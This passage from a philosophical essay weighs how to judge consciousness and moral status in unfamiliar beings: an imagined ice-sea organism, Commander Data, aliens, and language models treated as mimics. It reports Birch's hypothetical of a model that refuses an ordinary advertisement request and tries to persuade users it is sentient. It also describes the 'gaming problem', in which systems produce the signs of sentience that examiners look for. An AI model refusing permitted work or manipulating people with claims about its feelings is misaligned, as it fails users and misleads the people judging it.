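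These examples rely on intuitions about very strange machines and don't show which theory of mind is right, but they do show that Danaher's rule is only as reliable as the assumption that beings which match in the relevant ways also match mentally. He could accept this, and partly does so in his later paper, but he would have to give up his earlier claim that what happens inside a being doesn't matter ethically.

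The organism probably did evolve, which would remove one teleo-functionalist objection to its having a mind. If its ancestors survived because they backed away from heat, then backing away has a function in the sense teleo-functionalism requires. Observers would still need to know whether any of the organism's functions were mental, since kidneys also have functions in this sense.

### Looking for shared mechanisms

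Shevlin (2021), in *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?*, also compares a new being with familiar ones, but he compares their cognitive mechanisms. On his cognitive equivalence strategy, an artificial system has moral status of the psychological kind to the extent that it shares these mechanisms with beings, such as animals, that we already think have it. Shevlin leaves the exact list open, but Danaher's reply lists some of the capacities Shevlin has in mind, including working memory, memory for particular events, and an internal system that registers events as desirable or undesirable.

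Shevlin has a good hypothetical example of why behaviour might not be enough. A deep-sea slug reacts to injury much as a more complex animal does, but biologists then discover that mechanisms in its skin produce the whole reaction, without any central nervous system. Most people would become less confident that the slug was in pain. Real animals raise a similar doubt, because they sometimes go on behaving in fairly sophisticated ways after losing their heads or much of their brains. He also worries that engineers could build a machine to pass a particular behavioural test and do little else.

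Danaher answers the last worry by saying that people can also cheat tests that measure what happens inside the body. They beat lie detectors by controlling their breathing or clenching their muscles, and they can fool brain scans by directing their attention. He would give the slug moral status. He distrusts the intuition that it lacks moral status because its reaction starts in the skin, since this presupposes that the mechanism matters more than the behaviour. He compares the slug with people born with hydrocephalus, some of whom behave fairly normally although their brains lack structures that most people have. It would be wrong to disregard them because those structures are missing.

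Danaher's deeper objection is that nobody can study cognitive mechanisms without studying behaviour. Researchers can't tell what brain tissue is for just by looking at a slice of it under a microscope. They worked out what many brain regions do from the odd behaviour of people with damage to those regions, and they test working memory by setting tasks.

The comparison with hydrocephalus is weaker than it looks, because people with the condition still have human brains and human ancestors, and many can say what they feel, while the only evidence about the slug is its reaction to injury. The objection about mechanisms is right that researchers came to understand them through behaviour, but it doesn't follow that behavioural evidence must always override evidence about mechanisms. People first judged heat by touch, and they came to trust thermometers partly because the readings roughly agreed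 with what they felt. Now a thermometer can show that two bowls of water are equally warm even though one feels hotter. Similarly, what researchers learned about the brain from responsive people gave doctors a reason to doubt that Kate Bainbridge was unconscious, even though she wasn't responding at all.

Danaher admits that there is something of a paradox here. People need behaviour to work out what a cognitive mechanism does, and they need assumptions about mechanisms to make sense of behaviour. He suspects that people entered this circle by noticing what they themselves felt when they behaved in certain ways. The observers under the ice can't notice what, if anything, the organism feels when it behaves.

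Cognitive equivalence is therefore of little immediate help with the organism, because it requires comparing mechanisms and nobody knows what the organism's mechanisms are. The organism might even be like Shevlin's slug. One small reason to doubt this is that it later avoids the place, which a patch of skin that reacts to heat couldn't explain by itself.

### Commander Data

In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) gives a reason to doubt that looking inside the organism without harming it would remove all these difficulties. His example is Commander Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*. In one episode, a court has to decide whether a man who doesn't know whether he can reassemble Data may switch him off and take him apart.

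For his argument, Block adjusts the character Data to match humans in everything people know about the mind from common sense. Data's internal states have the same everyday causes as ours, affect one another in the same everyday ways and lead to the same behaviour. Nothing else about him needs to match, and his brain works on fundamentally different physical principles, perhaps using silicon chips.

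The match is a reason to think that Data is conscious, but further discoveries could cancel it. For example, researchers might find that all his brain states were of a kind that, in humans, only regulates a gland and never accompanies experience. Block stipulates that they find only that Data's brain is very different from ours. That doesn't show that he lacks consciousness, because nobody knows which features of a human brain are essential to it. Block concludes that we have no ground for a rational belief either way, and that we can't even say what such a ground would be. By a "ground" he means something strong enough for knowledge, though short of certainty, and he allows that there are weaker reasons on both sides.

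Block rejects the argument that, because like effects have like causes, pain must make Data say "ouch" if it makes a human say it. He describes two computers that perform the same calculations, one using electricity and the other using fluid in pipes. Fluid produces the results in one of them, but that is no reason to think there is fluid in the other.

He also explains why more science may not help. In humans, perceived brightness is proportional to the energy of the light raised to a certain power, and the other senses follow similar laws. If Data's responses don't follow these laws, this might be because the laws hold for all conscious beings and he isn't one, or because they hold only for brains like ours. Researchers couldn't tell which without already knowing whether Data is conscious. The science of consciousness has to start from humans and animals with similar nervous systems, so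 it is unclear how it could apply to a being that shares none of their relevant physical features. Even connecting your brain to Data's and seeing through his eyes wouldn't show whether he is conscious, since your own brain might be supplying whatever his lacks.

Brian McLaughlin objected that physical similarity matters more than Block allows. We are confident that babies are conscious, although they function very differently from adults, and we would be much less confident about a robot that behaved exactly like a baby. Block agrees that physical similarity is a substantial part of the case for other minds but denies that it is the whole case. He thinks its absence leaves open whether an entity is conscious.

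The argument depends on two assumptions: that consciousness is real and we can't simply define it by its role in behaviour and thought, and that it probably has a scientific nature. Someone who defines consciousness by its role can say straight away that Data has it. For everyone else the problem is serious, and Block notes that octopuses already raise a more complicated version, because they differ from us both physically and in how they function.

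The case that the organism is conscious is weaker than the case for Data in one way, since the organism shows only a little of the psychology that Data shares with us. But we know that Data's brain is fundamentally different from ours, and we don't know that about the organism. If someone looked inside it and found mechanisms much like those that accompany pain in animals, they would learn a great deal. If they found something wholly unfamiliar, they might be no closer to knowing whether warmth hurts it, which makes killing one to find out harder to justify than it first appears.

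### Could people simply decide?

If no evidence can settle whether Data is conscious, perhaps there is nothing to discover. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested something like this about robots with the same psychology as humans. He thought the question of whether they were conscious called for a decision about whether to treat them as fellow members of our linguistic community. Hartry Field and David Papineau put a similar view to Block. If explorers found an alien plant material that was like wood in some ways but not others, there might be no hidden fact about whether it was wood, and they would just have to decide how to use the word.

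Block replies that this doesn't work for consciousness. You could invent the word "Tuesdayconsciousness" for consciousness that occurs on Tuesdays, and it would still make sense to ask whether it feels the same as consciousness that occurs on Thursdays. Similarly, people could agree to use "conscious" in a sense that leaves out Data and still wonder whether being Data feels like anything. Block accepts that some beings, perhaps including fish, may be borderline cases, but our failure to find out whether Data is conscious doesn't make him a borderline case.

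He seems right about the organism at least. Agreeing not to call the result pain wouldn't make a warm probe painless. Putnam's suggestion is more plausible as a claim about how to treat the organism, because researchers have to decide whether to go on warming it, whatever they can find out. But his robots could take part in human conversation, while this animal may not be exchanging messages at all, so it is strange to offer it membership of a linguistic community.

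Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel want to drop hidden properties from the discussion. As Danaher summarises them, they object that philosophers start from properties humans have and work outwards, that many of these properties cannot be observed, and that similar methods once excluded women and slaves. They start instead from how other beings enter our lives, drawing on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that others intrude on us and demand a moral response. On their view, an animal can "take on a face", and so enter the moral community, when people name it or share their home with it.

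People can respond to something in this way when it has no mind at all. Köhler describes an experiment in which children aged nine to fifteen spent about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. It chatted and played a game with them and asked for a hug. Then an adult ordered it into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. The children's distress is easy to imagine, but a person was operating the robot remotely from another room. Once people learn this, they stop thinking that Robovie deserves moral consideration. Köhler argues that a relational view can explain the change only by saying that the first response was a mistake about Robovie's mind, which relies on the hidden properties the view was supposed to avoid. That seems right for distress at something's apparent suffering, though he leaves room for other kinds of moral regard, such as what people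 may feel for a magnificent oak.

If moral status depends on human responses, the organism will probably have little of it, because it doesn't live among people and has no expressions they can read. Researchers could name each individual they found, but this would change only how they felt about it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel don't intend their approach to give clear instructions, so it would be unfair to fault it for not giving them. Their objection to starting from human properties is still a useful warning here, because people may feel nothing for the organism just because it doesn't look like anything they usually care about.

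Murray Shanahan, who works on robotics and cognition, thinks we should approach very unfamiliar beings more practically, by arranging to interact with them in a world we share and seeing whether their behaviour makes sense to us as purposeful. We would then be better able to judge whether the language of consciousness fits them. He follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in rejecting the idea that consciousness is a private thing hidden behind everything a being does.

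This would improve on warm probes. Researchers could, for example, answer the organism's pulses and see whether it changed them in response. They would learn far more from a long exchange than from another withdrawal. But Robovie shows that an encounter can convince people when it shouldn't, and a failed encounter might mean only that the organism's senses or perception of time were too different from ours. Shanahan could say that enough contact and investigation would correct such mistakes. Block would say that even after unlimited contact, there could be a fact about the organism's experience that nobody knew.

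### Can either view be repaired?

Ethical behaviourism needs a being of agreed moral status that the organism resembles, and there isn't one. The obvious solution is to compare separate patterns of behaviour instead of whole animals, and Danaher recommends in a later paper using several comparisons where possible. Like a mouse, the organism backs away from heat, avoids places where something bad happened, and puts up with what may be discomfort to get good food. By Danaher's principle, we must then either accept similar duties to the organism concerning heat or accept that these patterns don't justify our duties to the mouse.

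Braitenberg's vehicle, with a few additions, shows all the same patterns as the organism, so if these are enough for moral status, the vehicle has it too. Someone could demand a longer list of patterns, but a clever builcould extend the vehicle to match it. It is more sensible to let what we know about the vehicle count against it. Its mechanism consists of a handful of parts, much like those in many devices that nobody seriously suspects of feeling anything. Merely having a known mechanism can't be the problem, since a dog's behaviour has a mechanism too.

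Behaviour would then give us a reason to think that an entity has moral status, but facts about its origin or organisation could defeat that reason. We would have such a reason for both the organism and the vehicle, but it would be defeated for the vehicle, while nothing so far defeats it for the organism. This version is much more plausible than the original. It is close to what Smids recommends, and it gives up Danaher's claim that evidence from behaviour is decisive.

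Cognitive equivalence has the opposite problem, because it depends on facts about the inside of the organism. Shevlin could fix this by describing mechanisms by what they do, so that researchers could test for them from outside. They might test whether the organism still avoids a place after a long delay, or how it chooses between unfamiliar combinations of heat and food. Passing such tests would be evidence of memory and of something that weighs good against bad.

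But researchers would still have to decide how closely a mechanism needs to match. If any lasting trace of the past counts as memory, a single wire in Braitenberg's vehicle has it. The organism, however, may not qualify if memory has to work through neurons, only because its body is unfamiliar. To choose a standard between these, researchers need some idea of which features of memory matter to feeling, and the evidence for that comes almost entirely from humans and other animals with nervous systems.

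## Should we presume that a capable stranger is conscious?

If the evidence about feeling comes almost entirely from animals with nervous systems, we may have no theory that applies to a stranger without one. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that we should still presume an alien is conscious if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways, and give up that presumption only when we find specific grounds for doubt.

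### The Copernican argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober call an entity behaviourally sophisticated if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation. They use these words as biologists do when discussing bacteria or birch trees, without implying anything about minds. Their example is a species that builds intricate devices to extract food and stores the food for later. Its members dodge threats well in advance and by narrow margins, use flexible signals to carry out joint projects while far apart, and fly spacecraft at least as good as ours. Roughly human ability is therefore enough for the presumption of consciousness, though a being could be conscious without it.

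Schwitzgebel and Pober assume that such beings have evolved, or will evolve, independently at least a thousand times in the observable universe. With about a trillion galaxies, that is one origin per billion galaxies. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, their 2026 draft, cites a survey of scientific estimates whose median was more than one technological civilisation per galaxy at some point in the galaxy's life. Their own figure is less than a billionth of that. A reader commenting on Schwitzgebel's *New Paper in Draft*, an online summary of the argument, asked what the estimates rest on if nobody has observed any alien technology. The question is fair, though meeting one capable stranger would make it much more likely that there are many.

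The next premise extends cosmologists' assumption that, until evidence shows otherwise, we don't occupy a privileged position in the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober propose that we likewise assume our consciousness doesn't make us special among behaviourally sophisticated beings. We know that we are conscious. If only ten in a thousand such species were, we would belong to a fortunate 1%, and nothing would explain our luck. They compare this to finding that we happened to live at the exact centre of the universe.

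This principle alone supports few conclusions about any particular stranger. In their draft, Pober and Schwitzgebel suggest that we would be strikingly lucky to be conscious if 2% of sophisticated species were, but less so if 20% were. Yet even at 20%, a stranger from a species picked at random would have an 80% chance of not being conscious.

Schwitzgebel and Pober therefore need a further step, which appeals to symmetry and simplicity. If some sophisticated species are conscious and others aren't, the division shouldn't be arbitrary, so we should expect some striking difference between the two groups. Finding that difference in a stranger would give us a specific reason to doubt that it is conscious. Until we have such a reason, we may attribute consciousness to any behaviourally sophisticated entity. They call this view Default Liberalism.

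The argument depends mostly on this step, which is also the step most open to objection. A difference can be important without being visible. If experience requires signals that travel in loops, for instance, a species with loops and a species without them might behave alike. Observers who had never looked inside either would have found no grounds for doubt, but only because they hadn't looked. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that the presumption applies even when we know virtually nothing about a being's insides, but they can point out that evolution makes some hidden differences unlikely. Block's lookup-table machine could never evolve, because the obvious way to act for a long time as if you had a long-term memory is to have one. Designs without loops usually need more parts, so the same reasoning counts against them, though less strongly.

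### Would we really be lucky?

The argument depends on consciousness being special, but anything looks special if you describe it in enough detail. The chance of dealing the jack of clubs, four of diamonds, seven of clubs, queen of spades and seven of spades, in that order, is less than one in three hundred million, yet nobody would suspect the dealer of cheating. They would if the cards were a royal flush in spades, dealt from ace down to ten, although that hand is equally likely. Schwitzgebel and Pober offer several explanations of the difference: the royal flush wins at poker, it is striking in itself, and a short phrase describes it completely.

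One view is that consciousness is more like a royal flush than an ordinary poker hand. Some philosophers regard it as the most valuable thing in the universe, and you would be far more upset to learn that you would never be conscious again than that you would never again weigh exactly what you weigh now. This view seems right. Having ten fingers isn't special in this way, which is why the same reasoning doesn't lead us to expect boulders with ten fingers.

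Choosing the comparison group is harder. Most things that contain carbon, such as lumps of coal, presumably experience nothing, so humans are very unusual in that group. Why should we expect to be typical of behaviourally sophisticated beings? Schwitzgebel and Pober answer that Copernican reasoning applies only where we lack evidence of a difference. We have good reason to think that coal isn't conscious, but no such evidence about very differently built aliens that can do what we do.

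A related worry is that we couldn't have found ourselves to be anything other than conscious. Suppose there are a thousand sophisticated species, and we are comparing the hypothesis that all of them are conscious with the hypothesis that only ten are. If we can treat ourselves as a random pick from the thousand, the probability that we are conscious is 100% on the first hypothesis and 1% on the second, so our being conscious favours the first by a hundred to one. But perhaps only conscious beings can find themselves anywhere at all. In that case we are a random pick from the conscious species, so the probability is 100% on both hypotheses and our being conscious favours neither.

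Schwitzgebel and Pober stated this worry separately in a 2024 draft. In the published paper, they reply that we can define an observer by behaviour. Every sophisticated species would then count as one, including any that study the stars without experiencing anything, and we would be a pick from the whole thousand. They add that if only conscious beings count as observers, we can't use the principle to judge whether aliens in general are conscious. That is true, and it is a reason to want the behavioural definition, but it doesn't show that the definition gives the right odds.

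The appeal to luck is therefore less secure than it first appears. The appeal to symmetry is stronger because it doesn't depend on the odds. Schwitzgebel and Pober ask us to imagine another alien looking at humans and all the other sophisticated species. It would presumably see us as just one of them, and anyone who thinks that we alone are conscious should be able to show this alien what sets us apart. Several philosophers and scientists think they might be able to do this by pointing to our biology.

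### Does consciousness need our kind of body?

Godfrey-Smith (2023) describes the popular view that minds are "substrate-neutral", meaning that the material matters only in practical terms, as long as it has the right organisation. In the best-known argument for this view, an imaginary surgeon replaces the neurons in a person's brain one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person continues to behave normally and never reports a change. At the end the brain is entirely silicon, and if we believe the person's reports, silicon can support consciousness.

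The philosopher Rosa Cao objects that no chip could do exactly the same job as a neuron. A neuron's membrane has tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. Small differences in timing can have large effects later. The surgeon would probably need another neuron to reproduce all this. Pober and Schwitzgebel agree that the replacement argument fails, although they believe its conclusion that different materials can support consciousness.

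Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2026) distinguishes the computational roles that processes play in a brain from the biological processes that fill those roles, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about the paper. Block argues that many theories of consciousness overlook the possibility that what fills the roles is essential to consciousness. He describes two computers that do the same calculations, only one of which runs on fluid and is therefore wet, and suggests that consciousness might be more like the wetness than the calculation.

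Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, also connects consciousness with our nature as living organisms. He has suggested that it requires autopoiesis, the process in which a living thing continually rebuilds its parts and maintains a boundary with its surroundings. Godfrey-Smith has suggested that consciousness might require metabolism. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, replies that supporters of autopoiesis haven't explained why a system without it could not be conscious. He adds that a solar-powered robot that found energy, replaced its defective parts and built copies of itself might meet the minimum definition of autopoiesis anyway.

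Pober and Schwitzgebel's main answer is that these critics have concentrated on whether something without a human-like body could have human-like experiences. Even if it couldn't, a being made of something else might have experiences very unlike ours. They argue that sophisticated species have arisen many times, that these species differ substantially in their chemistry, and that some of the chemically different ones are conscious.

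The claim about chemistry has some scientific support. Life on Earth builds its proteins from twenty amino acids, and researchers have found thousands of alternative sets that would work well in certain respects. Silicon forms a much wider range of stable compounds in sulphuric acid, which occurs in the clouds of Venus, than in water. Life in that acid might use long chains of carbon with silicon atoms attached, though one group of researchers considers life with chains made of silicon itself almost certainly impossible. A sophisticated organism would also need many specialised cells and a way to coordinate them, but Pober and Schwitzgebel see no reason why only our chemistry could supply these.

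Another reader of Schwitzgebel's summary complained that the argument assumes what it sets out to show, which seems partly right. We can learn from the chemistry what bodies might be possible, but the claim that some of these other bodies are conscious depends on the Copernican principle, and anyone who thinks our biology is the important difference will reject the principle here. Pober and Schwitzgebel respond that we have no positive reason to think our substrate is the only one that can support consciousness. An opponent could reply that every being we know to be conscious has this substrate, but so does all known life on Earth, including bacteria, so this pattern can't show whether consciousness depends on the chemistry.

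The disagreement affects the ice-sea organism less than one might expect. It feeds, so it probably has a metabolism and maintains its own body. If consciousness requires something that general, the organism's unfamiliar chemistry is no obstacle. Block's position is much less favourable. According to Pober and Schwitzgebel, he holds that similarity to humans, at the right level of detail, is our only sufficient ground for attributing consciousness to other beings. Nobody knows whether the organism is similar to us in that way. The title of Block's forthcoming reply to Seth, *A Speculative Argument against Consciousness in AI (and Perhaps Some Invertebrates)*, suggests that he thinks even some animals on Earth may not be similar enough to humans.

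The dispute matters more for computers, and Pober and Schwitzgebel disagree about them. Pober would assume that current chips can't support consciousness until we have a reason to think they can. Schwitzgebel sees no reason to exclude any material that can support sufficiently sophisticated behaviour. But in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, he allows that a computer could match a frog's behaviour and broad functional organisation without being conscious, perhaps because carbon matters or because a brain does many things at once.

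### What would cancel the presumption?

Schwitzgebel and Pober intend the presumption of consciousness to be easy to overturn. Suppose that aliens with spacecraft had no complex way of representing themselves, or couldn't learn flexibly. Some theories treat one of these abilities as essential to consciousness, but even someone who accepted none of those theories might reasonably begin to wonder whether the aliens were conscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober don't say exactly which deficits would be serious enough to overturn the presumption. They also warn against expecting aliens to share our strengths, since aliens might be equally shocked by how bad humans are at formal logic.

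An alien's insides could also raise doubts about whether it is conscious. Their examples are aliens that turn out to be entirely empty or made of solid, undifferentiated wood. It is hard to imagine how such an alien could fly a spacecraft, but the examples show what kind of discovery would raise doubts. Failing to see nerves in the ice-sea organism is not such a discovery, because it doesn't show that the organism has none.

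The third way to cancel the presumption is to learn that the stranger is a mimic. Schwitzgebel and Pober take their account of mimicry from biology. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and predators learn to avoid anything with a monarch's wing pattern. Viceroy butterflies have evolved a similar pattern, which protects them because predators avoid it too. A toy that says "hello" when a child switches it on also imitates something because of how others respond to it, except that a designer chose the sound and nobody needs to be fooled.

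| | **Butterfly** | **Toy** |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Monarch | English speakers |
| **Mimic** | Viceroy | The toy |
| **Receiver** | A predator | A child |
| **Visible trait in the model** | Wing pattern | Saying "hello" |
| **Visible trait in the mimic** | Similar wing pattern | Playing the sound "hello" |
| **Hidden feature of the model** | Toxicity | An intention to greet someone |

In both cases, the model's visible trait normally indicates the hidden feature. The mimic has a similar trait because of how a receiver reacts to the resemblance, so its trait is not good evidence of the hidden feature, though the mimic may still have that feature. Real viceroys are more complicated than this standard account suggests, and they may be toxic to some predators. But finding out whether a viceroy is toxic would require testing the butterfly, because its wings aren't good evidence of toxicity.

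Resemblance or copying is not enough for mimicry. A cloud may look like a dog, but its shape has nothing to do with who is watching. If you cross a stream on the same stones as the person in front, you have copied them to keep your feet dry. A child who learns a new word by repeating it after an adult isn't normally a mimic either, because the child uses the word to show that they recognise the object. A baby's crying is normally a direct signal that it is unhappy.

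A consciousness mimic, as Schwitzgebel and Pober define it, has visible features that suggest consciousness. The best explanation of those features is that they were modelled on the features of another being, for the sake of a receiver who reads them as signs of consciousness in that being. The toy is a mimic that no one is likely to think conscious, but the same reasoning applies to far more impressive machines.

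### Language models as mimics

A large language model first learns by predicting human text. Training strengthens whatever makes its output match the text and weakens whatever doesn't. When a person says that the capital of California is Sacramento, it shows that they know the answer, but a language model says so because people have written it. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that different texts would have led to a different answer even if the world were the same. A system trained only in this way would answer "Los Angeles" if every text had named Los Angeles.

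When a person writes that they are lonely, the best explanation is usually that they feel lonely. When a language model produces the same sentence, we can explain it by the model's training on the writing of many lonely people and its training to produce text that users understand. The model might still have feelings, because training might have given it internal states like a human's if they helped it produce human text. Schwitzgebel compares the situation to a zoo whose keepers care only about pleasing naive visitors. A visitor who knew this couldn't tell whether a striped animal was a zebra or a painted mule.

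The mimicry argument becomes weaker as training moves beyond imitation. After the first stage, developers also reward language models for correct answers or successful actions, and some systems can use tools such as calculators. Rewarding answers that people like may make the mimicry stronger, but rewarding success at a task doesn't depend on resemblance to humans. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players at the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Its moves were good because they won games, so mimicry isn't needed to explain them. Schwitzgebel thinks the argument would no longer apply to a future system that learned mainly from acting in the world in this way, and that doubts about its consciousness would need some other basis.

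For the language models he discusses in January 2026, he still finds scepticism reasonable, because their resemblance to humans comes mostly from the first stage of training. That judgement depends on how much of a system's behaviour imitation explains, so it needs revisiting whenever developers change the training. The explanation may also vary between behaviours of the same system. Imitation could best explain a sentence about loneliness, while success at a long and unfamiliar task might owe more to training that rewarded success.

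Sophisticated machines also create a problem for the Copernican argument. If we knew that some of these machines were not conscious, we would know that we were unusual among sophisticated beings, just as we know we are unusual among things that contain carbon. Schwitzgebel and Pober suggest three ways out. We could suppose that sophisticated mimics are rare in the universe, leave mimics out of the comparison, or stay undecided about whether the machines are conscious. The last seems the most consistent with their position, since they argue only that a mimic's behaviour is poor evidence of consciousness. But we may not always be able to stay undecided. If someone showed persuasively that a sophisticated machine that was not a mimic had no experience, that would count directly against presuming that sophisticated aliens are conscious.

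### Knowing what the examiner wants

Birch describes a related difficulty that he and the philosopher Kristin Andrews call the gaming problem. Researchers look for sentience using a short list of signs, which is probably incomplete and may include mistakes. A system games the list if it produces the signs because people treat them as evidence of sentience, without being sentient. Birch saw something similar when he managed a charity's money and looked for funds that avoided fossil fuels. Some of the funds had large oil companies among their biggest holdings, because the companies had worked out how to satisfy the funds' criteria.

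Behaviour can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built robotic patients that show human expressions of pain when pressed, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. A visitor who didn't know this might be horrified. But the robot only has to register pressure and display the matching face, and no credible theory implies that this is enough for pain.

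Language models are a much harder case because their training text is full of information about how people describe feelings and which descriptions other people believe. Birch imagines asking one for an advertisement for a soldering iron. It refuses, says that it is anxious and miserable, and insists on convincing you that it is sentient. He admits that this would slightly raise his estimate of the probability that it was sentient. But he would still suspect that it was following a hidden instruction, or that persuading users served some other goal, such as keeping them interested.

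Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed a test for machine consciousness. It checks whether a machine easily grasps ideas such as ghosts, reincarnation and swapping bodies, which they expect to come naturally to a conscious being. To stop the machine from simply repeating what people have said, the testers would prevent it from reading about consciousness. Birch replies that a language model needs an enormous amount of text to work, and nobody could check it all for every mention of such ideas. Schneider later added a requirement that the machine's internal processes resemble those behind consciousness in humans or animals. Birch points out that a machine that met this requirement would deserve to be taken seriously however it answered the test's questions. He recommends looking for computational features that a system can't fake in conversation.

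Training that rewards success in the world could weaken the mimicry argument without reducing the gaming problem, if the system had also learned from human writing. It would still have the information it needed to produce convincing signs, and success at some tasks might depend on convincing people. Crabs, like other animals, lack this information, so Birch thinks their apparent signs of pain deserve to be taken more at face value. He says the same of a neuron-by-neuron computer copy of an animal's brain.

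Like the crab, the ice-sea organism can't have learned what human observers find convincing, so they have no reason to suspect that its behaviour is a performance for them. But they can't examine its parts without killing it. A language model is in some ways the opposite, because its developers can examine its parts but its statements about its feelings are poor evidence.

### When nobody knows where the stranger came from

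Schwitzgebel and Pober reject what they call the Parity Principle, which says that we should apply the same tests to aliens and robots and draw the same conclusions if they do equally well. In their view, if an alien walks out of a spaceship and greets you, you should presume that it is conscious. You should not presume this of a robot that rolls off a production line and greets you in the same way, because somebody designed it to produce greetings that people recognise.

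If an alien and a robot were the same in every respect that matters to consciousness, either both would be conscious or neither would. The argument therefore doesn't imply that robots matter less or that having a designer prevents something from being conscious. But we don't know which respects matter to consciousness, so we have to rely on indirect evidence, including an entity's history. On teleo-functionalism, by contrast, history helps determine whether a thing has a mind at all. Treating history as evidence also means that the presumption could lapse for a living alien if it turned out to be a mimic.

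Schwitzgebel and Pober would presume that a stranger of unknown origin isn't a mimic. Mimicry needs a model, a receiver and unusual pressures, and most features of most organisms are unrelated to it. Even a machine that another civilisation sent across the galaxy would probably be built to explore, take measurements and repair itself, not to delight someone by resembling something else.

Presuming that a capable stranger is conscious is a reasonable starting point, but its behaviour could quickly give us reason to revise that presumption. If something under the ice addressed explorers in fluent English, it must have acquired English from humans. It might have picked up our broadcasts and learned what the words meant, or somebody might have built it to produce whatever humans respond to. The explorers would have to find out which before they could trust its reports of pain. The more closely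 a stranger's signs match ours in ways that its own needs don't explain, the more reason we have to ask how the match came about.

Mimicry isn't needed to explain why the ice-sea organism backs away from warmth. Heat damages many kinds of body, so an organism could evolve to avoid it even if no other organism observed its behaviour. The ice-sea organism could still be a mimic of some local kind. For example, it might send pulses like those of a dangerous neighbour to keep predators away. But this would cast doubt only on whether the organism was dangerous. Gopher snakes sound like rattlesnakes when they shake their tails in dry leaves, so we shouldn't infer venom from the rattle. The resemblance gives us no reason to think that gopher snakes feel less than other snakes do.

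### Does the presumption cover the ice-sea organism?

The argument doesn't depend on which planet the ice is on, since Schwitzgebel and Pober say that their principle would also apply to a sophisticated species on Earth that humans had never noticed. But their main argument doesn't apply to the organism, because it hasn't shown anything close to human ability. Crossing a warm zone for rich food is modest goal-seeking. The pulses might be complex communication, but nobody has shown that they carry messages or seen the organisms cooperate.

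They extend the argument to simpler life. It would be remarkable if Earth were full of conscious animals without language while similarly complex creatures almost everywhere else were not conscious. So if we are justified in regarding a kind of life on Earth as conscious, we should presume that equally complex or sophisticated life elsewhere is conscious too. Their draft illustrates this with larger numbers. If each of a trillion galaxies has, over its lifetime, a million planets where life reaches the level of vertebrates, octopuses and some insects, there will be 10^18 such planets. It would be strange if consciousness existed only on those whose life shared our chemistry.

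Under the extension, the answer depends on which animals you already believe are conscious. Someone who thinks that only mammals and birds are conscious will probably not presume that the organism is. Someone who includes crabs has more reason to, because a crab also retreats from harm and might tolerate some discomfort to get what it wants. But that person would still have to show that the organism is as sophisticated as a crab, and observers have recorded only a few responses, all of which an extended Braitenberg vehicle could reproduce.

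People's confidence that crabs are conscious rests on what they know about crabs' nerves and ancestry as well as on crabs' behaviour. The extension lets us apply that confidence to an equally complex stranger without finding the same nerves in it, but it doesn't show that a particular stranger is equally complex. So there seems to be a serious possibility that the ice-sea organism is conscious, but not yet enough reason to presume that it is. Evidence that it learned flexibly or cooperated through its pulses would strengthen the case considerably, even if nobody ever found out what it was made of.

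### From consciousness to moral status

If observers did find such evidence and came to presume that the organism was conscious, they still wouldn't know that warmth hurt it. They would be presuming only that it had some kind of experience, which might be nothing more than a constant faint brightness. To show that warming it was wrong for the organism's own sake, they would need evidence that warmth felt bad to it, or that it consciously cared about staying cool.

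The gap is much narrower for aliens with spacecraft. They pursue goals and depend on one another, so if they are conscious, it would be surprising for success and failure never to affect their experience. Their plans and agreements might also meet Kant's standard.

Cancelling the presumption would not prove that a stranger lacks moral status. A mimic may be conscious even though its behaviour doesn't show that it is. The philosopher Geoffrey Lee has also raised the possibility that aliens might lack consciousness but have some other property that gives their lives just as much meaning and value. Such a property is hard to imagine, but we would be poorly placed to rule it out in beings whose inner lives, if any, we had never shared.

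## What happened when biologists met organisms they did not understand?

Nobody has met anything like the ice-sea organism, but biologists have often had to make sense of creatures whose insides they couldn't see or didn't understand. In several cases later researchers learned much more, so we can check the first conclusions against their findings. Some observers had credited a creature with too much and others with too little. The errors that later researchers corrected were about what the creature was or could do, not what it felt.

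### Trembley cuts a polyp in half

In 1702 the Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek wrote to the Royal Society about tiny creatures, now called *Hydra*, that he had found on the roots of water plants. They stretched, contracted and grew young from their sides. He drew them but did not study them further. Nearly forty years later, as *Spontaneous electrical low-frequency oscillations* recounts, Abraham Trembley, a tutor working in the Netherlands, rediscovered them in a pond. He couldn't tell whether the small green polyp he had found was a plant or an animal.

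Abraham Trembley knew that plants could regrow after cutting and believed that animals could not, so he cut a freshwater polyp in half. Both halves grew into complete polyps, which suggested that it was a plant. But the polyps also caught prey with their tentacles, fed themselves and turned somersaults, abilities that naturalists associated only with animals. The rest of the evidence also favoured an animal, so he gave up the belief that animals could not regrow.

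That rule already had known exceptions. In the 1680s, French naturalists had described lizards regrowing lost tails, according to *Chip Off the Old Block*, and Odelberg (2004), in *Unraveling the Molecular Basis for Regenerative Cellular Plasticity*, mentions a 1712 study of crayfish regrowing their claws. Naturalists were surprised that a piece of the polyp could become a whole animal, which made regrowth a way of reproducing. Many naturalists then believed that every animal developed from a preformed miniature, and they could not easily explain how one cut could supply two miniatures.

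*Linalool acts as a fast and reversible anesthetic in Hydra* explains that *Hydra* has a few thousand nerve cells arranged in three networks. Trembley couldn't have seen them with his lenses, and he classified the polyp as an animal by watching it eat. Observers of the ice-sea organism, who have seen no nerves either, can take some encouragement from this. But knowing that the polyp was an animal didn't tell Trembley whether cutting it hurt, and a map of its nerves doesn't settle that either.

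### Loeb, Jennings and the large amoeba

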